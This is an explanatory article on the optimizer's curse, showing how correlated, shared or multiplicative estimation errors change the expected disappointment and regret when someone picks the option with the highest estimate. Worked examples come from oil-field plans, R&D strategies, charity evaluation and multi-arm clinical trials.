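# How correlated estimation errors change the optimizer's curse

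## The optimizer's curse when errors are independent

Under the optimizer's curse, a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than that estimate, even when each estimate, taken by itself, is right on average. The effect appears wherever people rank options by imperfect estimates, such as when firms compare investment projects or charity evaluators compare programmes. A better-known, related effect is the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize's value.

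Smith and Winkler named the effect and gave it a simple model in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), but others had noticed it earlier. K. C. Brown published a note in 1974 on the apparent bias in revenue estimates for capital projects, and J. R. Harrison and J. G. March described the pattern in *Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises* (1984). Harrison and March used "postdecision surprise" to mean the gap between what a choice turns out to be worth and what the decision maker expected. When people choose the option with the highest estimate, the surprise is unpleasant on average.

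### The model

A decision maker faces n options. Option i has a true value μ_i, which is what an unlimited analysis would find it to be worth. Nobody can afford the unlimited analysis. In Smith and Winkler's illustration, a consulting study costs $50,000 where working out the true value might cost millions. The study produces a value estimate V_i, which differs from the true value by an estimation error ε_i:

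V_i = μ_i + ε_i

The decision maker then picks the option with the highest V_i. An option's true value is an average over its possible outcomes, so a drilling project with a true value of $10 million can still end in a dry hole. The curse concerns errors in the analysis, not bad luck afterwards.

The base case assumes that the estimates are conditionally unbiased, meaning that, given the true values, each estimate is right on average. It also assumes that each option's error is drawn independently from the same distribution, so knowing the error in one estimate does not help predict the error in another.

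The standard deviation, σ, measures the size of the noise. It is roughly how far a typical error is from the average error (strictly, the square root of the average squared distance). If the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two thirds fall within one σ of the average and about 95% within two.

Expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Smith and Winkler first calculate it for three options that are all worth exactly zero, with estimates that have independent normal errors of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be above or below zero, so all three are below zero one time in eight. In the other seven cases, the highest estimate is above zero and the chosen option looks better than it is. The highest estimate averages 0.85, and because the true value is always zero, the expected disappointment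 is also 0.85.

The average overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation of the estimates. If three equally good projects have estimates with a standard deviation of $2 million, the highest estimate will be too high by $1.7 million on average, whatever the projects are really worth.

For other numbers of options the calculation needs the average of the highest of n independent standard normal draws, which has the symbol e_n. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, goes through the steps. The highest draw lies below some level x only if all n draws do, and the chance of that is Φ(x)^n, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw lies below x. Differentiating gives the probability density of the highest draw, and averaging x over that density gives

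e_n = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx

where φ is the density of a single draw. The integral has to be evaluated by computer for most n, and Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives a few lines of code that do it. When all options are equally good, the expected disappointment is σ × e_n.

| Number of options | Expected disappointment, in units of σ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
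| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 7 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

With a single option there is no selection, so there is no curse. As the number of options increases, the disappointment grows, but more and more slowly. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives 1.74 for fifteen options, and the integral yields 2.04 for thirty and 2.51 for a hundred. Going from ten options to a hundred adds about as much as going from one to four.

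### Why the average disappointment is never negative

The examples use normal errors and options of equal worth, but the direction of the effect depends on neither. The proof compares the option the decision maker chose with the option that is truly best:

V_chosen − μ_chosen ≥ V_chosen − μ_best ≥ V_best − μ_best

The left-hand quantity is the disappointment. Replacing μ_chosen with μ_best cannot increase it, because no option has a higher true value than the best one. Replacing V_chosen with V_best cannot increase it either, because the chosen option has the highest estimate. The right-hand quantity is therefore the estimation error of the truly best option. The true values alone determine which option is best, and the estimates are conditionally unbiased, so this error averages zero. The average disappointment is therefore at least zero. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö add that it is strictly positive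 whenever there is some chance of picking the wrong option.

The winning estimate is biased upward even though the estimate for any option named in advance is unbiased. Over many repetitions, option 2's error averages zero, but its average is positive over the repetitions in which option 2 has the highest estimate, because a positive error makes option 2 more likely to win.

### Disappointment and regret

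A decision maker who is disappointed has not necessarily chosen badly. Regret is the true value of the best option minus the true value of the chosen one, and it can behave quite differently from disappointment. With Smith and Winkler's three worthless options the expected disappointment is 0.85 and the regret is exactly zero, since no other choice would have been any better. The reverse can also happen in a single decision. Suppose one option is worth 350 and its estimate is 350, while another is worth 400 but its estimate is only 340. The decision maker picks the first, gets exactly what the estimate promised, and has still given up 50. (The words are not standard. Ben-Haim, for instance, uses "regret" for what is here disappointment.)

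An identity in Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, a paper on picking the best treatment from a randomized experiment, connects the two:

disappointment = (highest estimate − true value of the best option) + regret

In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example in which the disappointment has two parts. Charity programme A would save 350 lives and programme B would save 400. The evaluator overestimates A by 100 and B by 10, so A appears to save 450 and B 410, and A gets the money. The disappointment is 100 lives. Half of it is regret, because B would have saved 50 more lives than A. The other half is the difference between the winning estimate of 450 and the 400 lives B would have saved.

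When the estimates are conditionally unbiased, the overshoot in brackets is never negative on average. As Berman and colleagues point out, the average of a maximum is never less than the maximum of the averages (an instance of Jensen's inequality), so the highest estimate is on average at least as large as the best true value. Expected regret therefore cannot exceed expected disappointment, but this is not guaranteed when the estimates are conditionally biased.

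If the estimates have independent noise of equal size and nothing else distinguishes the options, the decision maker's best choice is the option with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the blog *Statistical Modeling*, likewise attributes the problem to the naive forecast of how much the optimizer's decisions will deliver, not to the decisions themselves.

### When the options differ in true value

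Smith and Winkler remark that equal true values are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not separate the options. They also looked at three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ, again with errors of standard deviation 1. As Δ grows, the best option is chosen more often, and its estimate is unbiased, so the disappointment shrinks.

The 2006 paper printed incorrect figures for this case, and copies containing them still circulate. Tim Nieman, a consultant, spotted the problem. Smith and Winkler (2007) traced it to their simulation model and published new numbers in a correction.

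| Separation Δ | Chance of picking the best option | Expected disappointment, corrected | As printed in 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

A separation of one standard deviation removes little more than a third of the disappointment, even though the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time at that separation. The reduction would be about three quarters if the old figures were correct.

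The misprinted column almost exactly matches the overshoot in the identity above. At Δ = 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 1.22. That is 0.22 more than the best option's true value of 1, but 0.54 more than the average true value of the option the decision maker picks, which is sometimes the middle one and occasionally the worst. The difference between the two columns is therefore the expected regret, 0.32 in this row. Regret is zero when the options are identical, rises to about 0.33 near Δ = 0.8, and falls to 0.16 by Δ = 2. It is largest at moderate separations, where mistakes are still common and the options differ enough for mistakes to matter.

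In most real problems the true values are unevenly spaced. titotal simulated thirty charity programmes whose true effects follow a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars, with independent estimation errors of standard deviation 50. Over ten thousand runs, the estimate for the top programme was typically about 50 lives per million dollars too high, or about 25% above its true effect.

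A short calculation gives nearly the same answer. The variance, which is the standard deviation squared, adds up when the parts are independent. The estimates therefore have a variance of 100² + 50² = 12,500 and a standard deviation of about 112. The highest of thirty averages 2.04 × 112, or 228 lives. Of the variance, 10,000 parts in 12,500 come from real differences between programmes, and on average the same share of the winner's lead, 80%, is real. That makes 183 lives, and a disappointment of about 46. The truly best of the thirty would save 204 on average, so the regret is a little over 20. Writing τ for the standard deviation of the true values, the general formula is

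expected disappointment = e_n × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

which reduces to σ × e_n when τ is zero and all options are equally good. (Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy scales estimates down by the same real share.)

All of this assumes that every option's error has the same standard deviation. titotal also ran a version in which half of the thirty programmes had errors four times as large, with true effects no better on average. One of these noisy programmes ranked first 93% of the time. An evaluator who ignored them and funded the programme with the highest estimate among the rest would have saved nearly twice as many lives. So even with independent errors, when some are larger than others, ranking by raw estimates leads to a worse choice as well as an overestimate of its effect.

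### Covariance, correlation and the assumption of independence

Two more measures, covariance and correlation, describe how errors move together. Suppose the estimates of two options each miss by exactly 10, high or low with equal chance, and over many decisions they miss in the same direction three times out of four. The product of the two errors is +100 when they miss in the same direction and −100 when they don't, so its average, the covariance, is +50. (If the errors did not average zero, one would first subtract their averages.) The size of the covariance depends on the units, so statisticians usually divide it by the product of the two standard deviations, here 10 × 10, to get the correlation ρ, which is 0.5 in this example. Correlation ranges from −1, when the errors move in exact proportion in opposite directions, to 1, when they move in exact proportion in the same direction.

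The values of e_n in the first table assume independent errors. The proof that the average disappointment is never negative assumes only conditional unbiasedness, so correlation can change the size of the average disappointment but cannot make it negative. Independence is also the less realistic of the two assumptions in many settings, because the same analysts often value every option with the same forecasts and method. Smith and Winkler expected the estimates to be positively correlated in practice.

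## An error shared equally by every option

The simplest way for errors to be correlated is for every estimate to contain the same one. Suppose a manufacturer is choosing among three suppliers of an engine for a new tractor, and its analysts overestimate the tractor's sales by $2 million. They count those sales in the value of all three deals, so each deal looks $2 million better than it is. An error of the same size in every option's estimate is a common offset, c. Whatever else is wrong with an option's estimate is its private error, e_i:

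ε_i = c + e_i

A decision maker who ranks options looks only at the gaps between estimates. For any two options i and j, the gap is

V_i − V_j = (μ_i + c + e_i) − (μ_j + c + e_j)

= (μ_i − μ_j) + (c − c) + (e_i − e_j)

= (μ_i − μ_j) + (e_i − e_j)

The offset c cancels when any two estimates are compared, so the same option ranks first even if c is large or doesn't average zero. The true value obtained and the regret are therefore the same with or without the offset. Shortlists are also unaffected, because second and third place don't change either.

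Statisticians who model consumer choice rely on the same fact. *The BCHOICE Procedure*, part of a SAS software manual, notes that adding a constant to the value of every alternative does not change the choice. Simulation engineers create shared errors on purpose. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Common Random Numbers*, study the practice of running competing designs on the same random numbers, which is meant to reduce noise in the comparison.

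### What the offset does to surprise

Disappointment compares an estimate with a true value, so the offset does not cancel:

disappointment = V_chosen − μ_chosen = c + e_chosen

Adding c to every estimate doesn't change which option is chosen, so e_chosen stays the same. Expected disappointment therefore changes by the average of c.

If the offset averages zero over many decisions, expected disappointment does not change. With three worthless options and private errors of standard deviation 1, it stays at 0.85. But the disappointment varies more from one decision to the next. If the offset is unrelated to the private errors, its variance adds to theirs, and an offset of standard deviation 1 raises the standard deviation of the disappointment from about 0.75 to 1.25. The chance of a disappointment greater than 2 rises from about 7% to about 18%, and the chance that the chosen option is worth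 more than its estimate rises from one in eight to one in four.

An error shared by every option adds its average to the expected disappointment. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö calculated this for equally good options whose estimates are all half a standard deviation too high. The expected disappointment rises from 1.03 to 1.53 standard deviations with four options, and from 1.54 to 2.04 with ten. Subtracting half a standard deviation from every estimate removes the increase without changing the ranking.

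The offset can also be negative. If analysts understated all four options by 1.03, the decision maker would make the same choice, but the average disappointment would be zero. If they understated the options by more, the average surprise would be pleasant. The proof that average disappointment is never negative does not cover this case, because it assumes conditionally unbiased estimates.

Whether an offset averages out depends on how long it lasts. An estimate of the oil in one field affects decisions about that field, and the next field gets a new estimate with a new error. But if a company counts on the same $2 million subsidy in every project valuation for five years and never receives it, its disappointments won't average out over those years.

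An offset also doesn't average out over projects that a firm undertakes together. Suppose a firm has already committed to five projects, and each estimate has a private error with a standard deviation of $1 million. Some overestimates cancel underestimates, so the error in the total has a standard deviation of only about $2.2 million. Adding a shared offset that also has a standard deviation of $1 million raises that figure to about $5.5 million, because the offset enters the total five times.

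### Shared inputs that multiply

Smith and Winkler, in a passage that Ben-Haim reprints, gave two examples of how estimates come to share errors. Alternative plans for developing an oil field may all use one estimate of the oil in place, the total amount underground. Alternative strategies for an R&D project may all use one probability of technical success. An error in either input makes the options' errors correlated, but it doesn't necessarily shift every option's estimate by the same amount, because the input multiplies something that can differ between options.

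An R&D strategy that costs K_i and pays W_i if the technology works is worth p × W_i − K_i, where p is the probability of success. If the analysts overestimate p by 0.1, they overestimate each strategy's value by 0.1 × W_i. Two strategies that lead to the same product at different costs have the same payoff, so their errors are equal and cancel when the strategies are compared. If one strategy would pay $100 million and another $60 million, the errors are $10 million and $6 million, and the comparison favors the first strategy by $4 million too much.

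The same applies to the oil field. Suppose the field holds 500 million barrels, but the analysts believe it holds 600 million. Each barrel extracted earns $20 before development costs. Plan B has more wells than plan A, so it costs more and extracts more of the oil.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the oil extracted | 30% | 40% |
| Development cost | $1.0 billion | $2.1 billion |
| True value | $2.0 billion | $1.9 billion |
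| Value estimate | $2.6 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Estimation error | $0.6 billion | $0.8 billion |

The company picks plan B and loses $100 million as a result. The estimates for both plans share an error of $0.6 billion, which cancels when the company compares them. Plan B's estimate has a further error of $0.2 billion, which reverses the ranking. If both plans extracted 30% of the oil and differed only in the type of platform, the errors would be equal and the company would choose correctly.

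Even plans that extract the same amount of oil can have unequal errors in their estimated value. In Oracle's *Oil Field Development Problem Statement*, an exercise for planning software, the planner chooses a production rate, a facility size and a number of wells. A high production rate does not reduce the total extracted, so an error in the estimated reserves adds the same number of barrels to every plan. But a faster plan would sell those barrels sooner, and companies value early income more than late income, so the error in its estimated value would be larger.

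Two studies of Brazilian offshore fields suggest that errors in inputs shared by every plan can change which plan is best. *Differential evolution for early-phase offshore oilfield design* treats the oil in place and well productivity as uncertain, and finds a range for the best number of wells. If these inputs only added a constant to the value of every plan, there would be a single best number. *Early field planning using optimisation and considering uncertainties* also finds that the best number of wells depends greatly on the uncertain inputs, and that designs based on average inputs are profitable but suboptimal. Both studies varied other inputs too, so they do not show how much of the effect comes from the oil in place.

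A shared factor does less harm when it multiplies the whole value of every option, costs included. If three options are worth 10, 20 and 40 and every estimate is 1.5 times too high, they appear to be worth 15, 30 and 60. The order is unchanged, but the gap between the best two has grown from 20 to 30. A buyer who has to pay 25 extra for the best option would wrongly think it worth the money. (For positive values, taking logarithms turns the factor into an ordinary offset, since log V_i = log k + log μ_i when V_i = k × μ_i. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö correct highway bids by one such factor, about 1.027.)

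If each estimate also includes a private error, so that V_i = k × μ_i + e_i, the ranking can change. A factor above 1 makes misranking less likely because it widens the true gaps between options relative to the private errors, while a factor below 1 makes it more likely.

### Comparisons with an option outside the pool

The offset cancels only if both sides of a comparison contain it. Doing nothing often has a known value, say zero, and then the comparison is

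V_i − 0 = μ_i + c + e_i

which still contains c. The same thing happens with a fixed threshold for adoption, or with a rival programme that another team has valued by a different method. Economists who study consumer demand meet the same issue. Nevo (2000), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Estimation of Random-Coefficients Logit Models of Demand*, explains that such models need an "outside good", the option of buying none of the brands. Without it, an equal price rise on every brand would not change the quantities sold.

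Consider ten projects that are each truly worth −1, and a status quo known to be worth 0. The right decision is to reject all ten. If the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, a project looks better than the status quo only when its error is more than two standard deviations above average, which has a probability of 2.3%. The chance that this happens to at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.977^10, or about 20%. When a standard normal offset is added to all ten estimates, the chance rises to about 41%, although the ranking of the ten projects is exactly the same. It depends heavily on the value that c happens to take:

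| Offset c | Chance that at least one project appears to beat the status quo |
|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.03% |
| −0.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.0 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 82% |
| 1.0 | 99.9% |

Adopting any of these projects loses 1, so the expected regret also doubles, from about 0.21 to 0.41. The expected disappointment, counting a rejection as zero, rises from about 0.25 to 0.72. Although the offset averages zero, the firm mostly adopts a project when c is high, so the offsets behind its adopted projects are positive on average. The offset can also make the firm reject good projects. If all ten projects were worth +1, private errors alone would almost never lead the firm to reject all of them, but with the offset it would do so between 4% and 5% of the time.

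In this example the offset is added to the private errors, so each estimate is noisier than before. If the same total amount of noise were entirely private, the chance that at least one project appears to beat the status quo would be 87% instead of 41%. The average number of projects that appear to beat it is about 1.9 either way, so a shared offset concentrates the false positives in fewer decisions.

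The same thing happens in clinical trials that test several treatments against one control group. The estimated benefit of each treatment is its patients' average result minus the control group's. If the control patients happen to do unusually badly, every treatment looks better by the same amount. In *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials*, Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018) calculated the error rates for two treatments that are no better or worse than the control, with a 5% false positive rate for each comparison.

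| | Two separate trials | One trial with a shared control group |
|---|---|---|
| At least one false positive | 9.75% | 9.08% |
| Both treatments wrongly found superior | 0.06% | 0.46% |

These figures are for groups of equal size. If the control group is twice as large as each treatment group, its average is less noisy and the 0.46% falls to 0.27%. *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* (Molloy, White and colleagues, 2022) also reports that sharing a control group reduces how much multiple tests raise the chance of at least one false positive, but makes further false positives more likely once there has been one. Howard and colleagues consider the shared control group an advantage when the treatments compete with each other. In separate trials, a treatment could look best just because its own control group did badly.

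### Mistaking selection for an offset

A threshold can cause disappointment even when there is only one option and nothing to rank. *The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the systematic overvaluation that arises whenever someone chooses an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a positive threshold. A firm that reviews its past projects will see this overvaluation and may mistake it for an error shared equally by every option.

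The natural response is to deduct the average shortfall from every new estimate. This is a form of reference class forecasting, which the UK Department for Transport uses when it appraises large projects. Antler and Bachi (2026), in *Naive calibration*, modelled what happens when the records cover only projects that went ahead. In their example, a project's revenue is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The estimate equals the true revenue with probability p and is otherwise a random number from the same range, so over all projects the estimates are right on average. The entrepreneur goes ahead only if the estimate is high enough, and she records only those projects. Her deduction eventually settles at

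deduction = cost × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

If a project costs 0.4 and p is 0.6, the deduction is 0.1. The deduction would make no difference if the entrepreneur were picking the best of several projects, but here it raises the lowest estimate she accepts from 0.4 to 0.5. Someone who knew how reliable the estimates were would accept anything above 0.33, because a low estimate may be random, and projects with random estimates bring in 0.5 on average. The entrepreneur therefore turns down every project with an estimate between 0.33 and 0.5, even though these projects are profitable on average. Antler and Bachi suggest that this may explain why many firms demand returns far above their cost of capital. Their main results also hold for a percentage deduction.

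### How much to spend

An offset can also affect the size of a budget. Suppose a firm has five possible projects that cost $2.5 million each and would bring in $5 million, $4 million, $3 million, $2 million and $1 million. With a fixed budget of $7.5 million, it funds the best three even if it overestimates every project by $1 million. If it instead funds every project that seems to earn more than it costs, the same overestimate leads it to fund the fourth, which appears to bring in $3 million, and it loses $0.5 million on that project. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite Malmendier and Tate (2005), who found that overconfident chief executives invest too much because they systematically overestimate their projects' returns.

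A fixed budget doesn't always prevent the problem, because projects can differ in cost. Suppose one project costs $1 million and brings in $2 million, while another costs $10 million and brings in $25 million. They return $2.00 and $2.50 per dollar spent. If the firm overestimates the income from each by $1 million, the apparent returns are $3.00 and $2.60, so a firm that ranks projects by return per dollar will put the wrong one first.

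## Partly correlated errors and the noise in pairwise differences

In practice, errors are often neither independent nor identical. For instance, two plans for the same oil field share an estimate of the oil in place, but analysts can misjudge each plan's drilling costs separately. Ben-Haim reprints Smith and Winkler's example, which compares independent errors with perfectly correlated ones and extends easily to the cases in between. In the example, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low.

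If the errors are independent, both estimates are too low one time in four. Otherwise at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker picks an overestimated option. The chosen option is thus one unit worse than estimated 75% of the time and one unit better 25% of the time, so the expected disappointment is 0.5 units. If the errors are perfectly correlated, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the expected disappointment is zero.

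For partly correlated errors, the answer follows from the definition of correlation. Here ρ is the average product of the two errors, and the product is +1 when they have the same sign and −1 when they don't. The errors must therefore have opposite signs with probability (1 − ρ)/2. When the signs are the same, high and low are equally likely and cancel out on average. When the signs differ, the decision maker always picks the overestimated option and loses one unit relative to the estimate. So

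expected disappointment = (1 − ρ)/2

With a correlation of 0.75 this is 0.125. With a correlation of −1 it is 1, twice the figure for independent errors, because exactly one of the two estimates is too high every time, and that option always wins.

A more general rule lies behind this result. The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of two unbiased errors is zero in the long run, so for any two equally good options

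expected disappointment = half the average size of the gap between the errors

Whatever the two errors have in common drops out of the gap.

### Two options with different true values

The gap between errors also decides how often the decision maker picks the wrong option. Its standard deviation is the difference noise, s. If the two errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, then

s² = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

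When the errors are independent, the last term is zero and the variances add. Positive correlation reduces the noise in the difference, and negative correlation increases it.

Suppose option 1 is worth d more than option 2, and the errors are normal and unbiased. Option 2 wins only if ε₂ − ε₁ is greater than d. That gap averages zero and has a standard deviation of s, so

chance of misranking = Φ(−d/s)

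Each misranking costs d, which gives

expected regret = d × Φ(−d/s)

For the disappointment, start with option 1's error, which averages zero. Picking option 2 instead changes the error by ε₂ − ε₁, and the decision maker does so only when this gap is greater than d. Averaging the gap over those cases, and counting zero for all others, gives

expected disappointment = s × φ(d/s)

where φ is again the density of a standard normal draw. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, published formulas and tables for the greater of two normal variables in the most general case. The tables available until then covered only independent variables with equal averages and equal variances.

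If the true difference is 1 and both errors have a standard deviation of 1, the formulas give these figures:

| Error correlation ρ | Difference noise s | Chance of misranking | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 2.00 | 31% | 0.70 |
| −0.5 | 1.73 | 28% | 0.58 |
| 0.0 | 1.41 | 24% | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.24 |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 8% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.00 |

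A mistake here produces a regret of exactly 1, so the expected regret equals the chance of misranking. Going from independent errors to a correlation of 0.75 cuts the regret by two thirds and the disappointment by three quarters, although each estimate on its own is as inaccurate as before.

The last row holds only if the two errors have the same standard deviation. If the correlation is 1 but the standard deviations differ, the difference noise is |σ₁ − σ₂| rather than zero. The two oil plans described earlier are an example. Plan A is worth $100 million more than plan B, but plan B extracts a larger share of the oil. Suppose the only error is in the estimated amount of oil in place, with a standard deviation of 100 million barrels. The plans' errors are then perfectly correlated, with standard deviations of $600 million for plan A and $800 million for plan B. The difference noise is $200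 million, so the company picks the worse plan 31% of the time. On average, it gives up about $31 million, and the chosen plan is worth about $70 million less than its estimate.

The company is disappointed on average because the direction of the error affects which plan it picks. It picks plan B, which has the larger overestimate, when it overestimates the oil by enough, and plan A, which has the smaller underestimate, when it underestimates the oil. The correlation still helps a great deal. If the errors kept their sizes but were independent, the noise in the difference between the two estimates would be $1 billion, the company would pick the worse plan 46% of the time, and the expected disappointment would be nearly $400 million.

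Making one estimate more accurate can lead to worse choices. In the row with a correlation of 0.9, the decision maker picks the wrong option about 1% of the time. If an analyst halves every error in the first option's estimate and leaves the second estimate alone, the correlation is still 0.9, but the difference noise rises from 0.45 to 0.59, and the chance of misranking to between 4% and 5%. Most of the error that the analyst removed had been cancelling the same error in the second estimate, which now remains in the difference.

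### Many equally correlated options

With more than two options, the simplest pattern is one in which every error has the same standard deviation σ and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, each error behaves like the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part is a common offset, so it affects neither the ranking nor, as long as it averages zero, the expected disappointment. The private parts are independent and have a standard deviation of σ√(1 − ρ). If all n options are equally good, then

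expected disappointment = σ × √(1 − ρ) × e_n

| Number of options | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 0.79 |

Disappointment is proportional to the square root of one minus the correlation, so moderate correlation reduces it fairly little. A correlation of 0.5 removes 29% of the disappointment, and removing 90% takes a correlation of 0.99. With a correlation of 0.75, choosing among ten options produces less disappointment than choosing among three with independent errors.

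A correlation of 0.75 halves the disappointment with normal errors, but it removed three quarters of it in the high-or-low example. In that example, the two errors are either identical or two units apart, and a higher correlation makes the two-unit gap rarer but not smaller. With normal errors, a higher correlation shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. So the disappointment depends on the shape of the error distribution as well as on the correlation and the standard deviations.

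The same substitution works when the options differ in true value. Equally correlated errors lead to the same choices as independent errors of standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves this standard deviation, which affects the choice in the same way as doubling the distance between the options. Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ can therefore serve for correlated errors too. At a correlation of 0.75, the disappointment is half the figure in the row for 2Δ.

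| Separation Δ | Picks the best option, ρ = 0 | Picks the best option, ρ = 0.75 | Expected disappointment, ρ = 0 | Expected disappointment, ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 33% | 33% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 50% | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 59% | 78% | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 66% | 87% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| 1.4 | 83% | 98% | 0.39 | 0.04 |

When the options are nearly equal, correlation roughly halves the disappointment but barely improves the choice. When they differ more, it also improves the choice and reduces the disappointment by much more than half.

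### Replacing private error or adding to it

In the formula for n options, shared error helps the decision maker only if σ stays fixed, which means that shared error replaces private error and each estimate is as inaccurate as before. If shared error is added to the private error, both the correlation and σ rise. Suppose ten equally good options have private errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the analysts also make a shared error with a variance of 3. The total variance is 4, so σ is 2, and the correlation is 3/4. The expected disappointment is 2 × 0.5 × 1.54 = 1.54, the same as without the shared error.

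How a high correlation changes the expected disappointment depends on how the firm measured σ. Suppose it compared a representative set of past estimates with what the projects turned out to be worth, and found a typical error of $2 million. That figure includes the shared error. If the firm then learns that errors within a decision have a correlation of 0.75, it should expect only half the disappointment that the formula for independent errors predicts. Suppose instead that the firm got the $2 million by having different analysts value the same project with the same sales forecast. An error in the forecast doesn't show up in their disagreement, so the figure covers only private error, and learning about the shared error shouldn't change the expected disappointment.

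Even when shared error replaces private error, it makes the disappointment from a single decision less predictable. With ten equally good options and independent errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen option is almost always overestimated, and the disappointment averages 1.54 with a standard deviation of about 0.59. At a correlation of 0.75, the average falls to 0.77, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.91. Roughly one choice in five then turns out better than its estimate, so a firm that reviews only a few decisions could easily miss the curse.

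### Negative correlation

Errors can be negatively correlated when the options compete for a fixed total. Suppose a retailer knows how much a region will spend across five new shops but not how the spending will divide among them. An analyst who overestimates the spending at one shop must underestimate the combined spending at the other four, because the five errors add up to zero.

With two options the correlation can go all the way down to −1, but with more options it can't, because several errors can't all move in opposite directions to each other. The variance of the sum of n equally correlated errors is

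nσ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

and since a variance cannot be negative, ρ cannot be lower than −1/(n − 1). Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, use the same range, and show how to obtain the averages and variances of the ranked values for any ρ in it from the independent case. The formula with √(1 − ρ) therefore also holds for negative correlations.

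If five shops are equally good and all correlations are the same, the lowest possible correlation is −0.25, which raises the disappointment from 1.16 to 1.30. For ten options the limit is −0.11, and the disappointment rises only from 1.54 to 1.62. Negative correlation matters mainly when there are two or three options. With two, the disappointment can rise from 0.56 to 0.80.

### Errors with an uneven pattern

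Real errors are rarely all equally correlated. Two plans by the same engineering team may share most of their errors, while a third plan from elsewhere shares few. There is usually no simple formula for such cases, though Clark gave approximations for more than two variables. The Sudakov–Fernique inequality lets us compare two error patterns without calculating either.

V. N. Sudakov and X. Fernique published the theorem in the 1970s. It concerns two sets of n jointly normal variables, X₁ to Xₙ and Y₁ to Yₙ, which all average zero. If

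average of (X_i − X_j)² ≤ average of (Y_i − Y_j)² for every pair i and j

then the expected maximum of the X's is no greater than the expected maximum of the Y's. Read as a statement about estimates, it covers only options of equal worth, because all the averages have to be zero. Vitale (2000), in *Some comparisons for Gaussian processes*, extended it to averages other than zero, as long as each X_i has the same average as its counterpart Y_i. The options can then have any true values. If one way of estimating them has no more difference noise than another for any pair of options, its highest estimate is no higher on average.

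Chatterjee (2008), in *An error bound in the Sudakov-Fernique inequality*, gives a short proof of the extended version. The proof gradually changes one error pattern into the other and tracks the expected maximum (strictly, a smooth approximation to it). At each stage, every pair of options contributes the difference between its squared gaps under the two patterns, multiplied by a weight. The weights are never negative, so if all the squared gaps are larger under the second pattern, the expected maximum can only rise. A pair's weight is large only when both options are near the top, so noise in the difference between two leading options raises the winning estimate much more than noise in the difference between two options that would rarely win.

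The condition doesn't include the size of the individual errors. Ten estimates whose errors have standard deviation 3 and correlation 0.95 have a difference noise of 0.95 for each pair, compared with 1.41 for ten estimates with independent errors of standard deviation 1. Errors in the first set are typically three times as large, but if the options are equally good, the expected disappointment is 1.03 for the first set and 1.54 for the second. In the extreme case, all errors are identical. *Lower Bound of Suprema for Gaussian Process* (Wei, 2024) uses that case to show why no useful lower limit on the expected maximum holds in general. The expected maximum of any number of identical variables is their common average.

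The inequality also bounds the expected disappointment when correlations are uneven. Suppose ten equally good options have errors of standard deviation 1, and the correlations between pairs vary from 0.5 to 0.8. Every pairwise difference is then at least as noisy as it would be if all the correlations were 0.8, and at most as noisy as if they were all 0.5, so the expected disappointment must be between 0.69 and 1.09.

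Chatterjee's error bound limits how far the highest estimate exceeds the best true value on average, for any true values and any correlations between the errors. The limit is S × √(ln n), where n is the number of options, ln is the natural logarithm, and S is the largest standard deviation of the difference between any two options' errors. For ten options with independent errors of standard deviation 1, the limit is 2.15. This is loose, because the average overshoot is 1.54 when the options are equally good and smaller when they aren't.

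Many firms pick several projects instead of one. Peccati and Turchi (2022), in *The discrepancy between min-max statistics of Gaussian and Gaussian-subordinated matrices*, prove a more general theorem that covers this case. Reducing the noise in every pairwise difference also lowers the expected sum of the k highest estimates or leaves it unchanged.

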